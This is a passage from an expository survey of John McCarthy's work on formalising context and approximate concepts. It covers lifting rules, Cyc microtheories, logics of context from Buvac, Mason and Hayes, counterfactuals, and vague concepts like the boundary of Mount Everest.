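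Even one sentence can involve two contexts. In "John McCarthy is at Stanford University, but he's not at Stanford today", the words "at Stanford" have two senses. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine wrote about "eternal sentences", which do not depend on context, but McCarthy doubted that any language could express one. He instead proposed relative decontextualization, in which the reasoner lifts everything from a discussion's several contexts into one common context above them. Sentences in that context are only "relatively eternal", because readers with other presuppositions may later have to go beyond it.

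### Dropping the assumption of gravity

McCarthy's most ambitious aim was a program that is never permanently stuck with its present concepts, because it can transcend, or go outside, whatever context it is in. If the program believes p without qualification, it can infer ist(c0, p) and so move to a new outer context, c−1, and it can repeat this step indefinitely. McCarthy saw that this alone would be pointless, since the new sentences would just be longer versions of the old ones. Transcending is useful when the new context drops an assumption of the old one. For example, the relations "on" and "above" implicitly presuppose a gravitational field, and a program might move to a context without that assumption.

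People managed something like this when they thought of weightlessness long before space travel. It wasn't easy. Jules Verne wrongly supposed that travellers to the Moon would feel pulled towards the Earth until some turning point, and then suddenly towards the Moon.

McCarthy's notation lets a program name its old context and state what that context assumed. He also suggested an object, truths(c0), for the set of all sentences true in c0. Transcending a context usefully would require default rules for lifting sentences to the new context, which he did not supply. It also seemed to require principles connecting a sentence with the statement that it is true, and these go beyond ordinary first-order logic. He called the question of when and how a program should transcend its outer context "entirely an open subject".

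One objection to contexts is that they are just shorthand. In *A Logical AI Approach to Context* (1996), McCarthy granted that one can always flatten a given set of sentences into a longer set that doesn't mention contexts. He replied that a program cannot refer to the flat theory as a whole, and so cannot transcend it. This is a real difference, but much of the case for contexts then depends on an ability that, by McCarthy's own account, nobody had yet tried to program.

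### The price of a jet engine

McCarthy also expected contexts to be useful in the shorter term. For example, General Electric and the Air Force might both keep databases of jet-engine prices, but with different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. A program that compares the prices needs a third context in which to represent what each price includes.

McCarthy and Buvac worked this out with invented figures and added the Navy, whose prices include spare parts and a warranty. The lifting rule for the Navy amounts to

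value(cNAVY, price(x)) = g(x) + g(s) + g(w),

where g gives General Electric's price for an item, and s and w are the spares and the warranty that the Navy expects to come with x.

General Electric lists the engine at $3,600,000, the fan blades at $5,000 and a two-year warranty at $6,000. The Navy's price includes all three, so it is $3,611,000. The Air Force also counts inventory costs, and if the formula for those isn't known precisely, the program could give only rough bounds. The arithmetic is trivial once the rules exist. It is harder to find out what each price covers, because the databases probably don't record it and someone would have to look it up in a manual.

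They handled conversation in a similar way. Each question creates a new context in which "yes" means the proposition the speaker asked about. In their example, General Electric bids $4 million for an engine, and the Air Force asks whether that includes spares. When General Electric says yes, the program can conclude that the price including spares is $4 million, although "price" was ambiguous when the company made the bid.

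### Microtheories in Cyc

Cyc tested contexts on a much larger scale. Doug Lenat, who led the project, recalled in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998) that by 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and that fitting every fact into one "flat" world had become increasingly difficult. His team divided the database into hundreds of contexts, many of them microtheories, which are theories of a single topic. Guha did most of the programming.

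Lenat judged this first version inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that the team permitted only trivial special cases. Partly for that reason, spelling out a context's assumptions brought little short-term benefit, and people rarely did it. If one context contained P → Q and another contained P, a program working in a third context could fail to conclude Q because it couldn't import both. People also found it hard to decide which context a new fact belonged in. Lenat proposed locating each fact in a space of twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail, and expected this to make lifting more efficient.

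Cyc still uses microtheories. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Bart Simpson, who is a fourth-grader in the microtheory for *The Simpsons* and a cartoon character in the one for the real world. The company says the database has about 25 million assertions. It requires consistency only within each context, so the database can include both Newtonian and quantum physics. Sowa's mailing-list post *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (2026) included an AI-generated summary that described Cyc as a single unified knowledge base. Doug Foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, replied that the summary was wrong and that microtheories still exist.

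Foxvog explained that users create a context for their project and choose which microtheories it inherits, for example one with flat space or one with curved space. After he left Cycorp, the company moved many facts about what kind of thing something is into the base that all contexts share. He criticised this change, objecting that Bilbo Baggins is not a hobbit in all possible worlds.

People outside Cycorp also use contexts. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, a guide from Northwestern University, recommends microtheories for separating, for example, an "explorer" in a strategy game from the Ford Explorer. Microtheories can also speed up reasoning, because the program doesn't have to search irrelevant knowledge.

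Inheritance of this kind, in which sentences move between contexts unchanged, is the simpler part of McCarthy's proposal. It has been a considerable practical success, keeping contradictory theories apart in a database of millions of facts. There is much less evidence that lifting rules that rewrite sentences, like those for the blocks, are practical on this scale.

### What kind of logic is this?

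McCarthy had published a derivation without a logic to justify it, and other researchers tried to supply one. Buvac and Mason (1993), in *Propositional Logic of Context*, treated ist as a modality, which is an operator that applies to sentences, as "necessarily" does. Each context has its own vocabulary, so a sentence can be meaningful in one context and not in another. They proved that their system is sound and complete, meaning that it proves exactly the sentences that are valid under their definition of truth. But propositional logic has no variables for objects, so it cannot express the rules about blocks. Buvac (1996), in *Quantificational Logic of Context*, added quantifiers, including quantifiers over contexts.

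If ist is a modality, perhaps contexts add nothing to ordinary modal logic. McCarthy and Buvac agreed that the propositional version reduces to a modal logic with one operator for each context. They replied that the version with quantifiers can also express

∀v (p(v) → ist(v, φ)),

which means that φ is true in every context with property p. This has no obvious translation into standard modal logic, because it quantifies over the operators. L3 depends on the same ability, since it covers the contexts of all situations at once.

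Varol Akman and Mehmet Surav took another approach, representing contexts with the tools of situation theory, Jon Barwise and John Perry's account of how meaning depends on limited parts of the world. McCarthy and Buvac considered theories of this kind similar to their own in many ways.

In *Context Mereology* (2007), Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the situation calculus, asked the more basic question of whether "not p is true in c" means the same as "p is not true in c". He gave the example of a day spent travelling through seven states. Neither "I am in Texas" nor "I am not in Texas" was true throughout the day. So if ist means "true throughout", ist(c, ¬p) and ¬ist(c, p) are different statements. They are equivalent only when the context is like a single instant, at which every proposition is either true or false.

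Hayes proved from six axioms that any context can be treated as a set of points, with every proposition either true or false at each point. The proof takes a part of the context that settles one proposition, then a part of that part that settles another, and so on until every proposition is settled. ist(c, p) then means that p is true at every point in c, so ist(c, ¬p) means that p is false at every point, while ¬ist(c, p) means only that p is false at one or more points.

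The only axiom Hayes regarded as seriously controversial is that no context contains a contradiction. The objection is that people's beliefs and documents often contradict themselves. Hayes answered that a program using classical logic could do little with a contradictory context except record it, and that Cyc requires its microtheories to be consistent.

The result also depends on contexts having parts, which makes sense for periods of time but is much less clear for fiction. The axioms imply that for every proposition, some part of the context settles whether it is true. No part of the Sherlock Holmes stories settles the maiden name of Holmes's mother, so the axioms do not fit McCarthy's own example. Hayes concluded that there is no single useful idea of context, and that each kind of context needs its own theory.

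In 1996 McCarthy answered the demand for a definition of context by comparing it to asking what a group element is. In mathematics, the elements of a group can be numbers, rotations or anything else that obeys the group axioms. But this comparison works only if contexts have useful axioms in common, and Hayes found it very hard to state any that were both plausible for every kind of context and strong enough to prove much. The two did not entirely disagree, since McCarthy had expected from the start that various notions of context would be useful in AI. He also thought that a theory of context in human life would probably have good axioms containing the term but no if-and-only-if definition of it.

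## Approximate objects and approximate theories

Contexts let a program track the assumptions behind a sentence, but the words in the sentence may still have no exact meaning. In *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy argued that this is normal and that a machine has to reason with such words. An approximate concept has no complete if-and-only-if definition but can still appear in sentences that are definitely true. An approximate theory uses approximate concepts or leaves out detail that a fuller theory contains.

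McCarthy claimed that nobody can make all the concepts of everyday reasoning precise, because people and robots have limited opportunities to observe the world and so lack the necessary information. No amount of computing power would supply that information. He added that his claim was not about physics and would hold even if physicists found laws that account for everything.

McCarthy had already raised this idea in *Notes on Approximate Theories* (1980), where he observed that many useful concepts "seem to dissolve when examined closely". Each attempt to define such a concept requires distinctions that its ordinary users have never heard of, and new examples then require more distinctions. He thought logic could handle these concepts nevertheless.

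### A mountain without an exact boundary

McCarthy's main example is the sentence

Climbed(Everest, 1953, {Hillary, Tenzing}).

A statement about who climbed Mount Everest can be definitely true, although nobody can say for every rock whether it is part of the mountain. A simple theory of mountaineering might contain only the names of mountains and of the people who climbed them. Such a theory can be complete, meaning that every sentence in its language can be proved or disproved, because the language has no terms for rocks.

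Bittner and Smith (2003), in *Vague Reference and Approximating Judgments*, explained why the sentence can be true even though Mount Everest has no exact boundary. Many different portions of rock have an equal claim to the name "Mount Everest". They differ in how much of the foothills they include, but they all contain the summit, so the sentence is true whichever one we choose. Even a sentence about the boundary can be definitely true. A guide who says that the party will cross the boundary of Mount Everest within the next hour is right if the party will cross every candidate boundary in that time.

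McCarthy rejected the view that each rock either is or isn't part of Everest and we just don't know which. He argued that different people may later refine the concept in incompatible ways, and that if there were a hidden fact about every rock, they could argue fruitlessly about whose definition was closer to it. He contrasted this with the question of whether George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the summit in 1924, which has a true answer that somebody may yet discover. His argument shows that a hidden boundary would be useless to a reasoner, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know.

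### Learning more and defining more

A child in a supermarket may know only enough about lemons to pick them out from the other yellow fruit. The child can improve this concept of a lemon by learning more, because lemons are a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has defined it. No continuous range of fruits lies between lemons and grapefruit, and biologists can discover new facts about lemons, for example by sequencing their DNA. The concept can even be exact within one shop, if all the small yellow items on the fruit shelves are lemons and no other items are.

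Taxable income, by contrast, is defined by law only up to a point. A taxpayer can learn more about which deductions the law allows, but beyond that point people thinking independently will not agree on how to refine the concept, and a court has to define it further. McCarthy wrote that there is no true notion of taxable income for economists to discover. In another note, he distinguished intrinsically approximate concepts from those fully defined by either nature or human convention.

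These examples don't all fit his explanation that the problem is a lack of information. More information would help with lemons. But if there is no fact about whether a certain rock belongs to Everest, no observation could settle the question, and someone would have to decide whether to count the rock as part of the mountain. His conclusion about machines still holds, because faster computation provides neither the observations nor the decisions.

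Approximate concepts can also stop making sense outside a certain range. Swatting a mosquito harms it, but McCarthy thought a mosquito's welfare over a year is undefined. The same is true of a person's wealth over 10,000 years.

### What would have happened

McCarthy wrote Whatif(p, x) for what x would be if p were true. Examples are McCarthy himself if he had gone to Harvard instead of Caltech, and the cake someone would have baked if they had known you were coming. Such objects are always approximate, because most questions about them have no answer, but some are more approximate than others. "What if another car had come over the hill when you passed" is much clearer than "what if wishes were horses".

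McCarthy suggested Whatif as a foundation for counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Costello and McCarthy, in *Useful Counterfactuals*, called a counterfactual useful if believing it can affect behaviour. For example, a driver who accepts that there would have been a head-on collision if another car had come over the hill will overtake more cautiously. The counterfactual also implies the ordinary fact that overtaking under those conditions is unsafe. It is harder to see what anyone could learn from "If Caesar was in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults".

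In *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986), McCarthy proposed that a program judge whether a counterfactual is true within an approximate theory whose quantities can vary separately, like coordinates. For example, the point x = 1, y = 2, z = 3 is √14 from the origin (McCarthy's note has √13 by mistake). If x were 7 and the other coordinates stayed the same, the distance would be √62, so the counterfactual "if x were 7, the distance would be 20" is false. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had proposed looking at the possible world most like ours in which the "if" part is true, but McCarthy objected that this gives a program no way of finding that world.

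McCarthy's everyday example is two ski instructors who disagree about why a beginner fell. One says bending his knees would have saved him, and the other says he needed more weight on his downhill ski. They can settle the matter by watching a video because they share a rough theory of skiing. In this theory, the skier is a set of masses connected by joints, and his movements and the slope determine whether he falls. The theory doesn't predict which movements he will make, so the instructors can vary the movements while keeping the slope the same.

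The computer scientist Judea Pearl, reviewing *Useful Counterfactuals*, agreed that a reasoner must hold some things constant, but complained that the paper did not explain how to choose them in a new case. His own method holds causal mechanisms constant. Suppose a captain orders a firing squad to shoot, and the prisoner dies. To work out what would have happened if one rifleman had not fired, a program first infers from the death that the captain gave the order. It then changes only the mechanism that made this rifleman obey, and concludes that the others would still have killed the prisoner.

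Costello and McCarthy replied that Pearl's example had no obvious use in daily life, but conceded that they had not addressed where the coordinates come from. The gap is serious because the answer depends on the choice of coordinates. The same point can be described by x, x + y and z. If x becomes 7 while x + y and z stay the same, y becomes −4 and the distance is √74, instead of the √62 obtained by keeping y and z the same.

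### Two theories of the same blocks

To show how one theory can approximate another, McCarthy compared two theories of blocks. T1 says only that one block is on another, which he wrote as On1(b1, b2). T2 uses On2(b1, b2, d), where d is the displacement of b1 from the centre of b2. Many T2 situations can correspond to a single T1 situation, since T1 ignores displacements. If σ is a situation in T2, let St1(σ) be the corresponding situation in T1. McCarthy connected the theories with two rules, one for each direction, which together amount to

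∃d Holds(On2(b1, b2, d), σ) ≡ Holds(On1(b1, b2), St1(σ)).

In words, b1 is on b2 in T1 exactly when it is on b2 at some displacement in T2.

Now suppose that a robot plans with T1 while the world behaves as T2 describes. Blocks B1 and B2 are on a table, and the robot wants B1 on B2. In T1, the action Move1(B1, B2) achieves this. But a physical robot has to put the block down at some particular displacement, so the corresponding T2 action is Move2(B1, B2, d). A function called Action12 translates between them:

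Action12(Move1(b1, b2), σ) = Move2(b1, b2, Displacement(b1, b2, σ)).

The displacement depends on the blocks and on the situation. McCarthy's formula has St1(σ) on the left instead of σ, but that would force the robot to choose the same displacement in all T2 situations that correspond to the same T1 situation.

If the robot starts in the T2 situation σ0, its one-step plan succeeds when

St1(Result2(Action12(Move1(B1, B2), σ0), σ0)) = Result1(Move1(B1, B2), St1(σ0)).

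Result1 and Result2 give the situation after an action in each theory. On the left, the robot makes the detailed move and we then ignore the displacements. On the right, we ignore the displacements first and make the simple move. The plan works if both sides give the same T1 situation. Plans with more steps need longer formulas of the same kind.

In this example, Move2 is guaranteed to get B1 onto B2, because under McCarthy's rule for T2 it always puts the block where it should go. The condition would matter more in a theory where a block placed too far from the centre can fall off. McCarthy called T2 "a tiny step from T1" towards the real world.

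### Cases that are undecided or contradictory

A real block can be partly on another block and partly off it. McCarthy dealt with this by giving separate conditions for "on" and "not on". The rule for "on" is

Cond1(s) → ist(Cblocks, Holds(On(x, y), s))

and the rule for "not on" is

Cond2(s) → ist(Cblocks, Holds(Not On(x, y), s)).

Cblocks is the context of the simple blocks theory, and ist is used to state what is true in it. Suppose Cond1 is "x rests squarely on y" and Cond2 is "x does not touch y". If x hangs halfway over the edge of y, neither condition holds, so the program concludes nothing about whether x is on y.

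If the conditions were badly chosen, a block might meet both. Cblocks would then contain a contradiction, from which any sentence follows in classical logic, so a plan made there would be worthless. The program's other reasoning would be safe unless strong lifting rules carried sentences out of Cblocks. Hayes's axioms for contexts would not allow Cblocks to be contradictory.

More generally, an approximate concept p may have a sufficient condition and a weaker necessary condition:

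suff(x) → p(x)

p(x) → nec(x).

Anything that meets nec but not suff is undecided. In special cases, however, the two conditions may coincide:

special(x) → (nec(x) ≡ suff(x)).

An approximate concept is exact for cases where everything that meets its necessary condition also meets its sufficient condition. For example, resting squarely on another block is sufficient for being on it, while touching it from above is only necessary. If a robot always puts blocks down squarely, every block that touches another from above also rests squarely on it. McCarthy similarly explained in 2006 that the blocks world works as long as the program never makes the robot leave a block in an ambiguous position.

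### When an approximate theory gives the right answer

McCarthy also sketched a model in which every fact is either true or false. Reality consists of facts r1, …, rn, where n might be as large as the number of atoms in a few grams of matter. An observer sees only a modest number of values o1, …, ok, which depend on reality. The answers to the observer's questions also depend on reality, but the observer has to use an approximate theory to work them out from the observations alone.

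In a small example, reality is just r1 and r2, the observer sees only r1, and the question is whether both are true. The theory answers yes when r1 is true and no when r1 is false.

| r1 | r2 | Correct answer | Theory's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | No | Yes |
| False | True | No | No |
| False | False | No | No |

The theory is right in three of the four states. McCarthy called states like these "lucky". An observer who sees that r1 is false also knows that the answer is right, but one who sees that r1 is true cannot tell. In his notation,

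KnowLucky(o1, …, ok) → Lucky(r1, …, rn),

so KnowLucky is a test on the observations that guarantees a lucky state.

A theory that always answers no would also be right in three states out of four. Which theory is better depends on how often r2 is true when r1 is, which the model can't express because it has no probabilities. McCarthy admitted he had no useful theories of this simple kind in mind.

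McCarthy's more practical example is the flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. He says the manufacturer specifies what it does when its two inputs are opposite, but not when they are the same. The digital theory therefore has gaps that no digital theory, however exact, fills. An electronic theory could describe what happens, but in that theory flip-flops differ from one another and change as they age.

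### Fuzzy logic and vagueness

McCarthy thought that fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, mostly addressed a different problem from the one raised by approximate concepts. In 1990, for example, the United States wanted Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait. A fuzzy theory would take "the United States wants" for granted and distinguish wanting something moderately from wanting it strongly. McCarthy was interested in how people could draw correct conclusions from the statement without an exact account of what it means for a country to want something.

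He gave a short derivation. The president says that the United States wants Iraq to leave, and what the president says, the United States says. If a country says that it wants something, it does want it. The last rule is

Wants(x, y) → ∃z (Does(x, z) ∧ Achieves(z, y)),

from which it follows that the United States will do something that gets Iraq out of Kuwait. Taken literally, this rule says that everyone who wants something gets it. McCarthy acknowledged that the necessary qualifications were missing, so the example shows that logic can express such reasoning but not that these particular rules are sound.

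Someone who knew the individual decision-makers might not need to talk about what the country wants. McCarthy had made the same point in his 1980 notes about American disapproval of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The idea of a disapproving nation might be useful to an Afghan who couldn't name a single American, but not to someone who knew more.

Philosophers usually discuss inexact concepts under the name of vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most of them agree that having borderline cases makes a word vague. McCarthy saw some overlap with his own subject, but he was mainly interested in reasoning that avoids borderline cases and in how theories with different amounts of detail are related. He complained in 2006 that the encyclopedia's article did not discuss how to formalise essentially vague concepts.

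In philosophical work on vague names, Bittner and Smith defined three zones for a name like "Everest": what belongs to every candidate for its referent, what belongs to only some, and what belongs to none. These definitions give the disputed zone sharp boundaries, but deciding what counts as a candidate seems just as hard as locating the edge of the mountain. Relating theories raises a similar difficulty. *Physics and Vagueness* defends the view that no precise point marks where a coarse model and a finer one stop agreeing. If so, the conditions under which an approximate theory works may themselves be approximate.

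McCarthy called his paper exploratory and conceded that he could not classify the different ways in which his many examples were approximate. A 2002 follow-up offered some preliminary formalisations, using a simple ontology with few philosophical assumptions. It captured some of his ideas, but to do so it allowed reasoning that is not always sound, so a program could reach a false conclusion from true statements.
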